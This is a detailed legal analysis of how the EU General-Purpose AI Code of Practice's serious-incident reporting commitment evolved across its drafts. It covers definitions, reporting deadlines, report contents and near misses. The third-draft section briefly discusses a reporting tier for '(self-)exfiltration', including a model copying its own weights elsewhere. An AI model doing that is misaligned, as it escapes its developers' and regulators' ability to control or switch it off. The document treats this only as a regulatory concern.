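# How the serious incident reporting commitment in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice changed from first draft to final text

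## The legal duty and the first draft of November 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its requirements concern AI systems, which are working products, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train and that other firms build into their own products. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the regulator, but the Act sets no deadline in days and doesn't list what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, fills in those details. Its commitment on incident reporting changed with each new draft after the first, from 14 November 2024 to 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and again in the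 final text of 10 July 2025.

### Who has to report, and from when

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national competent authorities, which enforce the Act in each member state. The article does not specify when a national authority should receive a report.

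A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) is presumed to have such capabilities, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Only a handful of models met that test in late 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli's analysis of the first draft for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

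Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without "undue delay" but sets no number of days, and it is unclear whether lawmakers left one out on purpose. By contrast, Article 52(1) gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has reached the systemic-risk threshold. Providers also can't take a deadline from Article 73, the Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, because draft guidance on that article from the European Commission (2025) expressly leaves the Article 55 duty aside.

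The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The AI Office began enforcement on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 55(1)(c), the definition of a serious incident or the dates for general-purpose models.

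The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It also describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred first step. Formal requests for information followed within weeks, on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55.

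### The Code and its authors

EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the Commission adopts. Article 56 of the Act instead provides for codes of practice. According to Caroli, this is because the rules for general-purpose models had to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, standards take much longer than that, and AI safety was a young field. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not adhere to the Code has the same duty and must show the Commission another adequate means of meeting it.

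The European Commission says that the Code imposes no obligations and does not extend those in the Act. Signing still has practical value because the Commission's enforcement for Signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with incidents.

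The AI Office appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts (the Chairs) wrote the text. The fourth group covered governance, including incident reporting. Marietje Schaake chaired it, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Work began in October 2024, and the first draft came out on 14 November. The Chairs had nearly 430 written submissions and a workshop with model providers to draw on. Participants then had two weeks to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a finished code, which the final text missed by about ten weeks.

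### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" which results, whether directly or indirectly, in at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
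- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company can recognise a death more easily than a breach of fundamental-rights law, which is a legal conclusion that a court may take years to reach. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which would seem to exclude a power cut that engineers repair the same day.

The words "AI system" create a larger problem for model providers, because a general-purpose model is usually only a component of such a system. Suppose a software firm builds a triage assistant for hospitals on another company's model, and the assistant wrongly sends home a patient who then dies. The malfunction is in the assistant, and the people who know about it work at the hospital and the software firm. The model's provider has the Article 55 duty but may have seen only ordinary traffic to its servers, or nothing at all if the software firm runs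 the model on its own machines.

One solution is to read the definition as if it were about models. A client note from the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), does this without comment, replacing the Act's "AI system" with "GPAI model" (for general-purpose AI). The resulting definition is workable and may be what the lawmakers intended, but it is not what they wrote. It also leaves unclear what it would mean for a model, apart from any product, to malfunction. For example, a model that writes malware when a user asks for it may be doing exactly what its training led it to do.

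The Act does connect models to incidents in recital 115. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding on their own. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" despite efforts to prevent risks. The word "use" covers what other firms do with a model, so the recital could apply to the hospital case. But "causes" is narrower than the definition's "directly or indirectly leads to". And "development" is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act. The recital makes clear that a model provider can have a serious incident to report, but does little to settle which incidents count.

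### What Measure 18 required

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is 36 pages long, and Measure 18, on serious incident reporting, takes up about one of them. The Chairs planned three levels of detail: Measures, Sub-Measures, and key performance indicators as evidence of compliance. Measure 18 has two Sub-Measures but no indicators.

The first draft's opening commitment on serious incidents follows Article 55(1)(c) closely, with two additions. Signatories would "identify" serious incidents as well as keep track of them, which implies actively searching for them. Incidents would count only "as far as they originate from" the Signatory's own models with systemic risk.

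That phrase introduced another, possibly narrow, test for the link between model and harm. If the triage assistant failed because the software firm had given it the wrong patient's records, the death arguably did not originate from the model, even though the model's output contributed to it. On that reading, a Signatory could leave out incidents that the Act covers. The Chairs did not explain the wording, and may have meant only that nobody has to report on a competitor's model.

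Sub-Measure 18.1 would have committed Signatories to setting up processes, with designated staff, to identify and document serious incidents and near misses and report them to the AI Office. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, though the draft does not define the term. This commitment went further than Article 55, since an event that harms nobody cannot meet the Article 3(49) definition of a serious incident. There is a good case for including near misses, because a regulator that hears only about serious incidents learns of dangers only after they have caused harm. But the category is hard to limit, because a large provider's filters block attempts at misuse all the time, and each could count as a near miss on a loose reading. Sub-Measure 20.4 overlapped with this commitment, because it had Signatories notify the AI Office whenever they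 had "strong reason to believe" that substantial systemic risk might materialise.

Under Sub-Measure 18.2, Signatories would define corrective measures in advance and explain when they might take them. The permissive wording would not have committed them to taking any of these measures. Still, Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report possible corrective measures, and a company that has already worked these out can report sooner.

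The draft did not define a serious incident, and its only timing requirement was the Act's "without undue delay". Reports were to contain "any relevant information" and possible corrective measures, but the draft did not list specific items. It also set no retention period, the minimum time for which a Signatory must keep its incident records. Measure 21 committed Signatories to document their adherence to the Code throughout a model's lifecycle, but it neither mentioned incident records nor set a number of years. The Act has no retention period for incident records either, although Article 54 requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep technical documentation for ten years. A Signatory that reported a death after three weeks, in a single paragraph, could not have known whether it had done enough.

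The Chairs acknowledged that the draft lacked detail. They had not had time to work out detailed proposals, wanted agreement on structure first, and planned to settle the details last so that the Code would be up to date. They also assumed that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk. Under their drafting principles, Sub-Measures should be specific, and providers should understand as clearly as possible how to satisfy them. Measure 18 did not meet that standard, so its gaps look more like unfinished work than a decision to give providers discretion. The second draft added a definition and a retention period, and the third added deadlines.

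### The questions the Chairs left open

The Chairs put two sets of questions to readers under Measure 18, one after the opening commitment and one after Sub-Measure 18.2. In the first set, they began by asking what a serious incident entails and whether the Code should use the Article 3(49) definition. Copying that definition would import the word "system" and the problem that comes with it. A new definition could create a duty that the Act does not contain, or excuse providers from one that it does. Leaving the term undefined would adopt the Act's definition by default, because the Chairs had stated that terms in the Code carry the Act's meaning unless the Code indicates otherwise. For risk assessment, they had already found a compromise in which the measures apply to models, but a provider that also runs systems on its own model takes those systems into account. That compromise would not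 have helped with the triage assistant, because somebody other than the model's provider runs it.

They also asked under what conditions a model should count as having "indirectly" led to a serious incident. General-purpose models have so many uses that one could be involved in some way in almost any harm. If the test is whether the harm would have happened without the model, it could cover a burglary in which the burglar used a chatbot to plan his route. Requiring the model to be the main cause would exclude most deliberate misuse, because the person misusing the model is always the more direct cause, and addressing misuse is a large part of the systemic-risk rules' purpose. Whatever the test, the provider would often have to apply it without undue delay to facts that only a customer or the police have.

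Another question was whether technical standards or best practices could allow automated or streamlined reporting. Automation needs fixed fields and categories, but there was not yet an agreed definition or a list of report contents to base them on. Software that can flag an outage also cannot easily judge whether fundamental rights have been breached. The modest eventual result was a template with fields for providers to fill in, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

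The Chairs asked which corrective measures are possible after an incident, whether the Code should specify when they are appropriate, and what processes would suit open-weight or open-source providers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a user, change the model or switch it off, but a company that has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded. It usually cannot see how they use those copies either, so even identifying an incident is difficult. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exception. Lawmakers knew during the negotiations that monitoring open-weight models after release would be a problem, as CSIS notes, and they left it unsolved. An open-weight provider following the first draft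 could have warned its users and released a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it.

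## The second draft of December 2024: a definition and a 12-month retention period, but no deadlines

The Chairs published the second draft on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. They had received 354 written submissions on the first draft and accepted comments on the second until 15 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Measure 18 became Commitment 17 and grew to about two pages. The Chairs called the whole text a work in progress and warned that even passages they had not revised could still change.

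The Chairs also included a short explanation of their changes. They wrote that respondents had been positive about the commitment on serious incidents but wanted to know what counts as one and how providers would identify and report them. Most of the new text deals with those requests. The explanation does not mention deadlines, and it is unclear whether any respondent had asked for them.

### A wider link between model and incident

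Commitment 17 adopted the Article 3(49) definition of a serious incident, "in the absence of other AI Office guidance". Because the AI Office can interpret the Act but not amend it, its guidance could have clarified what an incident involving an "AI system" means for a model provider, but could not have removed any of the four kinds of harm from the definition. Until such guidance appeared, Signatories would have had to apply a definition that lawmakers wrote for AI systems.

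The required link between the model and the incident changed more. In the first draft, incidents counted only "as far as they originate from" the Signatory's models. Under Commitment 17 of the second draft, Signatories would investigate "any suspicion of their model's involvement, direct or indirect, in a serious incident" and report the incident if they confirmed the suspicion. This wording would cover the patient who dies after the triage assistant gets the wrong records, because the model still produced the advice that sent the patient home.

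"Involvement" may even go further than the Act. Article 3(49) requires the AI system's malfunction to lead to the harm, at least indirectly. Commitment 17 kept that test for the incident but added a looser one for the model, which only had to play some part in what happened. The Chairs had asked in November when a model should count as having "indirectly" led to an incident. The second draft did not answer that question, so a provider still could not tell whether it had to report, for example, a burglary in which the burglar had used its chatbot to plan his route.

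In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers objected to the duty to investigate and asked the Chairs to limit it to "a reasonable suspicion of their model's involvement in a serious incident". The word "reasonable" would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will blame the model without good evidence. The proposed wording also omits "direct or indirect", without explanation. The Chairs had already eased the burden by letting Signatories spend more effort on severe incidents and on those with stronger evidence of the model's involvement.

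Under the second draft, Signatories would report to the AI Office, but the Chairs dropped the first draft's phrase about reporting to national competent authorities "as appropriate". Article 55 of the Act still requires those reports where appropriate, so a Signatory could have followed Commitment 17 exactly without meeting Article 55.

### Incidents that are "more feasible to identify"

Signatories would focus their search on serious incidents that are "more feasible to identify". The draft's examples cover three of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49) and leave out breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

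Under the clause, Signatories would still have had to report these infringements, but they would have had little reason to look for them. For example, if a journalist showed a Signatory that a recruitment tool built on its model was illegally rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, the Signatory would have had to investigate and report it.

The Chairs did not defend the clause, though there is a reasonable case for it. Discrimination rarely shows in a single output. Someone has to compare how the tool treats many applicants, and the employer holds those results, not the model's provider. The provider may not be able to see them. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* points out that developers often cannot access their business customers' data. Another industry response, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argues that monitoring finished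 systems raises privacy problems, and that it "would suffice" for model providers to act on reports from the firms that build and run those systems. Both papers discuss the draft's general monitoring provisions, but the same difficulty arises here.

Resources are also limited, and a search for deaths will probably turn up more than a search for biased decisions. The trade association ACT (2025) warned that the draft as a whole could overwhelm smaller teams. This concern applies less to Commitment 17, because few companies with systemic-risk models are small.

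One objection to the clause is that the Act lists the four kinds of harm without ranking them. Another is that incidents nobody looks for tend to go unreported. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the civil-liberties group CDT, criticises the next draft's list of risks and cites the incident duty as evidence that lawmakers meant the model rules to cover fundamental rights.

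The clause also fitted badly with two other parts of the second draft. Commitment 3 listed large-scale illegal discrimination among five systemic risks that every Signatory had to assess. Under Measure 8.2, Signatories would base their risk estimates partly on evidence from incident reporting. They would therefore have had little evidence of how often discrimination occurred when they estimated its risk.

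The kind of harm is also not a reliable guide to how hard an incident is to find. A provider can see from its own systems that a fault has exposed users' conversations to each other, which may well infringe data protection law, but it may never hear about pollution that followed from a model's bad engineering advice. The Chairs could have told Signatories to start with the incidents that were easier to find across all four kinds of harm, which would have saved effort without singling out fundamental rights. The third draft removed the clause.

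As for how to search, Signatories would choose methods that suited their business and their way of distributing the model. The draft suggested five:

- making it easier for third parties to report incidents, either to the authorities or to the Signatory;
- doing the same for users and downstream providers, the firms that build products on the model;
- checking user logs for worrying requests and outputs;
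- tracing content back to the model with watermarks or similar techniques;
- reviewing outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, dark web forums and independent research.

Open-weight providers lack such logs but can still read the news and take reports from downstream firms, which partly answered the Chairs' earlier question about open-weight providers. But downstream firms may not report every incident. The maker of the triage assistant, for example, has obvious reasons not to report an error that killed a patient.

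### "Undue delay" without a number

Signatories would judge whether a delay was undue by how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else outside the company could respond to it. They would take particular care to avoid delay in reporting ongoing incidents.

Two careful providers could apply these sensible considerations to the same event and report weeks apart, and Commitment 17 would not make either of them clearly wrong. Suppose that the triage assistant contributes to a patient's death on 1 March. The hospital switches it off that day, but twenty other hospitals keep using it, and the model's provider hears of the death on 3 March. One provider might report on 4 March and fill in the details later, reasoning that a death is the most serious kind of incident, that the fault is still present in the other hospitals, and that a regulator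 could warn them. Another might finish its analysis first and report in April, reasoning that the incident ended with the patient's death, that the software firm is already contacting its customers, and that the AI Office has nothing to add.

The draft also set no time limit for investigations, and Signatories did not have to report until they had confirmed their suspicion. A company that investigated slowly could report months after the event and still say it had reported promptly.

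The second draft set deadlines for other submissions to the AI Office, but none for reporting a serious incident, even a death. Signatories would have had five business days to give the Office an updated version of their safety framework, and two weeks to notify it of a planned training run above the Act's computing threshold.

The second draft may have left out deadlines to avoid going beyond the Act. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli notes that the Act does not explicitly provide for internal timelines, and recommends that time frames in the Code help companies rather than expose them to fines. A fixed limit can also become a target, so that a company with 15 days to report takes all 15. Without deadlines, however, the AI Office would have struggled to show that a report was late, and a company could not have known how many people it needed on call.

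Other parts of Commitment 17 made early reporting easier. Signatories would keep adding evidence to their reports and could note that they did not yet have some of the information. A report would not be an admission of wrongdoing, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to calm providers' fears about liability and reputation. This reassurance is limited, because a voluntary code cannot stop a court from drawing conclusions from the facts in a report.

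### What a report would contain

Signatories would follow the AI Office's guidance and templates once these existed. Until then, each report would contain eight elements:

- the start and end dates of the incident, at least approximately;
- the nature of the incident and the harm that resulted;
- a description of the incident, including the chain of events that led to it;
- a root cause analysis, covering as far as possible the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
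- the model that was potentially involved;
- the evidence of its direct or indirect involvement;
- what the Signatory has done or intends to do in response, if anything;
- what it recommends that the AI Office or national authorities do, if anything.

The root cause analysis is the most demanding requirement for a provider. In the triage case, the provider would need the patient records and instructions that the software firm gave the model, and might not get them. The draft's wording is also slightly inconsistent, because Signatories would report only after confirming that their model was involved, but would then name a model that was "potentially" involved.

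Providers disliked committing to templates they had not seen. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* proposes that Signatories commit to "considering" the AI Office's future guidance and templates, not to "following" them. The complaint is fair, because a company cannot estimate the cost of complying with a template before it exists. But if every company could have chosen not to use the templates, the AI Office would have found it harder to compare incidents across providers.

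Signatories could also reuse a report made under another framework, such as NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires operators in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to report significant incidents to national authorities, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. Reusing that report would save a company from writing up the same attack twice while still responding to it.

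But the AI Office might have learned much less from it. A NIS2 report concerns disruption to networks and information systems, and need not describe what a model produced or how it contributed to the incident. The second draft did not require Signatories to add the missing elements, so a brief early warning might have been enough. It also did not specify who must have made the earlier report. If the hospital had filed it, the model's provider would first have had to obtain a copy.

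### Near misses, records and response plans

The first draft would have required Signatories to report near misses. In the second, the Chairs only "encouraged" them to do so, and described a near miss as a case "where a serious incident was close to occurring". They presented the change as fixing an inconsistency in the first draft, whose opening commitment covered only serious incidents while a Sub-Measure added near misses. They did not explain why they weakened the requirement when they could also have fixed the inconsistency by adding near misses to the opening commitment.

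At least one respondent, ACT (2024), had asked the Chairs to go further and delete every reference to near misses, arguing that reporting them would "serve no public interest". That is hard to accept, because if police arrest someone who has already obtained working instructions for a weapon from a model, the regulator has good reason to want to know how the safeguards failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with the research literature on safety. A better argument for the change is that the firm commitment had gone beyond Article 55. The advocacy group CAIDP, by contrast, wanted firm requirements and complained that "are encouraged" appears 30 times in the draft.

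Signatories would keep the documents they produced while identifying, reporting and responding to serious incidents for at least 12 months. That is short, and the draft did not specify when the period began. Enforcement was due to begin a year after the duty did, so a Signatory could have deleted its earliest incident records at about the time the AI Office gained the power to demand them. Court cases over a death or discrimination also often last longer than a year.

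A short retention period has some merit, because incident files can contain users' private conversations and EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), from a professional society for computing, suggests five years as an example for a register of incidents, although it does so under the Code's copyright provisions. The third draft lengthened the 12-month period.

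Some respondents thought response readiness belonged elsewhere in the Code, and the Chairs moved it to Measure 4.5, making it part of the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which each Signatory sets out its risk-management policies. The wording hardly changed, and it kept the permissive "may" for corrective measures.

The move still had practical effects, because Signatories would give the Framework to the AI Office, which would see a company's response plan before any incident. Signatories would also publish the Framework, with redactions, and reassess it every six months. Commitment 17 had no performance indicator of its own, but a proposed indicator for the Framework set a target of written procedures for 100% of later commitments, including Commitment 17.

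However, Measure 4.5 did not list corrective measures or set a minimum standard for them. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted the Code to emphasise that these measures should be proportionate to the consequences of the incident. As the draft stood, a plan under which the company might warn its customers after a death would arguably have been enough.

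## The third draft of March 2025: deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The Chairs published it on 11 March 2025, after receiving 336 submissions on the second draft. Commitment 17 became Commitment II.12, with separate Measures on finding serious incidents (II.12.1), the contents of reports (II.12.2), timing (II.12.3) and record-keeping (II.12.4). The Chairs also restored the phrase about reporting to national competent authorities "as appropriate", which they had dropped in December.

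In their summary of changes, the Chairs wrote that respondents wanted clearer timelines and thought a tiered system might be appropriate. Others had asked how much evidence would oblige a Signatory to report. The Chairs responded by adapting Article 73 of the AI Act, the reporting rule for high-risk AI systems. Article 73 was a natural model because it already set deadlines for the same four kinds of harm. But it applies to companies that make finished products, and a model provider usually knows much less than they do about how an incident happened.

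### The four deadlines

Under Measure II.12.3, Signatories would send an initial report "immediately", and no later than a deadline that depends on the harm. The table compares these deadlines with those in the European Commission's official online text of *Article 73*.

| What happened | Third draft | Is suspicion enough? | The clock starts when the Signatory becomes aware of | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
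| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No | the model's involvement | 2 days, also for a "widespread infringement" |
| Serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or (self-)exfiltration of its weights | 5 days | No | the incident | No equivalent |
| Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | 10 days | Yes, if the Signatory suspects that the model caused it | the model's involvement | 10 days, for a death; a suspected causal link is enough |
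| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Yes, if the Signatory establishes a reasonable likelihood that the model caused it | the model's involvement | 15 days, for any other serious incident; a reasonable likelihood is enough |

The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Chairs wrote "business days" elsewhere in the draft. The Measure let Signatories miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances" but did not explain this exception, which Article 73 does not contain.

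The Chairs kept three of Article 73's deadlines and both of its suspicion standards, but changed some of the triggers. Article 73 sets a 10-day limit for reporting a death. The third draft applies that limit to "grave harm to a person's physical integrity". This must include death, because no other tier mentions it, and presumably some injuries, though it is hard to tell which. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a life-threatening injury and the permanent impairment of a bodily function as serious harm to health, which would give a Signatory 15 days to report. But an accident that leaves someone paralysed is surely also grave harm to their physical integrity, which would give the Signatory 10 days.

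The Chairs also left out widespread infringements, which Article 73 puts in the two-day tier. These are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests across several member states. If a model led recruitment tools in ten countries to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the deadline could be two days under Article 73 but would be 15 under the third draft. The Chairs gave no reason, but they may have thought that almost any infringement involving a general-purpose model could count as widespread, because firms all over the EU use the same few models.

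The suspicion standards fixed a weakness of the second draft, which let a Signatory delay reporting until it had confirmed that its model was involved. In the triage case, the provider that heard of the patient's death on 3 March and reported in April would now be late. Its deadline would be 13 March if it already knew that the assistant ran on its model.

Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but under the third draft it starts when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If the model provider reads about the death on 3 March but learns only on 20 March that the software firm used its model, its deadline is 30 March instead of 13 March. This is fair to model providers, who may read about many accidents without knowing which company's model was behind them. But it also favours a company that doesn't ask, because the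 period does not start when a Signatory merely should have known that its model was involved.

The third draft set its shortest deadline, two days, for infrastructure failures, but suspicion alone did not trigger it. A provider that suspected its model had helped cause the destruction of a power station could investigate before reporting, even though a fast warning matters most in such cases. The final Code added "reasonable suspicion" to this trigger, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

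The disruption must also be irreversible, which may not be clear within two days. The Commission's draft guidance gives examples such as patient records that nobody can restore, or a substation that would take years to replace. It advises makers of high-risk systems to send an initial report if they are still unsure when the two days run out, and a cautious Signatory could do the same.

To link the model to the harm, the Chairs replaced the second draft's "involvement" with wording closer to the Act. An incident or malfunction of the model must have "(directly or indirectly) led to" the harm, and involvement now matters mainly for the reporting deadlines. The Chairs still did not explain "indirectly". The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, published six months after the third draft, suggests one reading. It treats an incident as causing a harm if the harm would not have occurred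 in its concrete form without the incident. The guidance includes the case of a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis and then mistreats a patient, but excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the system's users. A similar test for models would cover the triage assistant and probably a good deal of deliberate misuse, since much of that is foreseeable.

### When Article 73 applies

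Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duty on model providers took effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave that as the expected date, and the amendment of July 2026 did not change it. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 73 because it is in Chapter IX.

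Article 73 may have little practical effect yet, because it binds providers of high-risk AI systems and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. Until December 2027, the maker of a recruitment tool could argue that its product is not yet legally high-risk, so it has nothing to report. A regulator could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted to. The new timetable, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, does not mention the article, so the question remains open.

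Providers of models with systemic risk cannot use this argument, because Article 55 does not depend on the high-risk classification.

### Is a stolen model a serious incident?

The five-day tier covers serious cybersecurity incidents involving the model and the exfiltration of its weights, meaning their removal from secure storage without permission. The draft's term, "(self-)exfiltration", also includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. The Chairs added this tier, which has no counterpart in Article 73, and do not explain why in their summary.

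The case for early reporting is strong here because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it anywhere, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. If the AI Office heard about the theft only after someone had used the copy to hurt people, it could do little. Commitment II.12 also applies throughout the "entire model lifecycle", which begins, under the draft's glossary, with the first act of planning a model. A Signatory would therefore have to report the theft of an unreleased model.

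But a theft on its own is probably not a serious incident under the Act. If hackers have copied a model's weights but not yet used them, nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed and the environment is unharmed. Serious harm to property seems the closest fit, since the weights are valuable. However, the Commission's draft guidance treats damage to property as serious when the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, and the developer's own copy still works as before.

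A breach that exposed users' conversations would be different, because it could infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Even then, the draft guidance would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale.

The third draft's glossary gives the definitions in Article 3 of the Act priority over any competing meaning in the Code, so a Signatory could have argued that the five-day tier covered only breaches that led to one of the four harms. The tier would then have added very little, because the other tiers already covered those harms.

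Four months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) stated that the AI Office considers Article 55(1)(c) to cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters". The Office reasons that these breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure.

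This explains why the Office wants to hear about a theft, but not why a theft would be a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) mentions only serious incidents, and lawmakers could have added security breaches. The guidelines also use the words "Apart from this" before tying "serious incident" to the four harms in Article 3(49), which strongly suggests that a breach alone does not meet the definition. A better argument might be that Article 55 aims to reduce systemic risks, and a regulator cannot supervise those risks if it does not know who has the model.

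The same passage addresses an older problem, the definition's use of the words "AI system". For general-purpose models, the Office reads the definition as covering an incident or malfunctioning of the model, as Steptoe did in 2024.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that hid a theft would risk a fine and would have to argue in court that the Act did not require a report. It would have a reasonable case. A Signatory would have a weaker one, because it would have promised to report the theft whether or not the Act required it. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the Code does not extend the Act's obligations. For the five-day tier, that view is right only if the Office has interpreted Article 55 correctly.

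### From the initial to the final report

Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the complete report. The Chairs turned this into three stages with time limits. A Signatory would update its initial report with an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

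Suppose that a Signatory becomes aware on 1 March that its model played a part in an irreversible infrastructure failure:

- The initial report is due by 3 March.
- If the Signatory files it that day, the first intermediate report is due by 31 March and the next by 28 April.
- The incident is resolved on 10 May, before a third intermediate report falls due.
- The final report is due by 9 July.

The initial report would contain most of what the second draft had required, and also identify the victims and the model version. Signatories could submit the root cause analysis later, which makes the two-day deadline much more realistic. A company can describe a failure within two days, but it may need weeks to work out why the model produced a particular output. Signatories could still mark details as missing and write less about less severe incidents.

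The Measure does not define when an incident is "resolved". In the example, this could be when engineers restore the service, when the Signatory corrects the model, or when investigators agree on the cause. Resolution is harder to establish for stolen weights, because nobody can be sure that every copy has been recovered. A Signatory might have to send the AI Office an intermediate report every four weeks for years, or declare the incident resolved while the thief still had the model. Open-weight providers would face a similar problem with old copies of a faulty model.

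Reports could affect other obligations under the Code. If a serious incident report showed that a Signatory's Safety and Security Framework was no longer adequate, the Signatory would have to reassess it. The draft would also exempt a new model from outside assessment before release if it was at least as safe as a suitable model already on the market. A model with serious flaws, such as those revealed by an unmitigated incident, could not be used for that comparison. These consequences make the reports more useful, but they also give companies an incentive to doubt that their model was involved.

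### What the Chairs removed

The third draft removed the clause that let Signatories focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", which had allowed them to put less effort into finding infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The Chairs wrote that a number of respondents had raised concerns about the clause. The draft also gave these infringements their own deadline.

Signatories could still choose how to search for serious incidents. Measure II.12.1 lists much the same search methods as the second draft, but only as examples joined by "or", so a Signatory could arguably have relied on news reports alone if that suited its business. Log analysis would have to preserve privacy, and Signatories would do it only where it was "technically, legally, and commercially feasible". This condition is an improvement because it limits one search method rather than one kind of harm,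 but the word "commercially" would have let a company skip log analysis because of its cost.

The Chairs also proposed a recital explaining that companies need to prepare before an incident because information about its causes is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a Signatory hears of the harm. In the triage case, the provider could not reconstruct its model's output if it had already deleted the logs. The reasoning is sound, but keeping logs for this purpose is in tension with the privacy limits on logging in the same Commitment.

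The third draft also removes the duty to investigate "any suspicion" of the model's involvement, which model providers had criticised. Signatories would instead investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents and use the results in their risk analysis. They would no longer commit to following the AI Office's templates, a commitment providers had also objected to.

Signatories also lost the option of reusing a report made under another framework, such as NIS2. Reusing a report would have saved them work, but that report might have left out the model's role. The Chairs did not explain the change.

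The second draft had encouraged Signatories to report near misses. The third mentions them only as the last item in a serious incident report, where a Signatory would list any known cases in which "a similar serious incident was close to occurring" beforehand. Under this Commitment, a near miss would therefore be reported to the AI Office only if a similar incident later happened. If police caught someone who had got weapon instructions from a model, the provider would not have to mention it until someone else carried out a similar attack. Investigators could still use these past near misses to see whether a company had ignored warnings.

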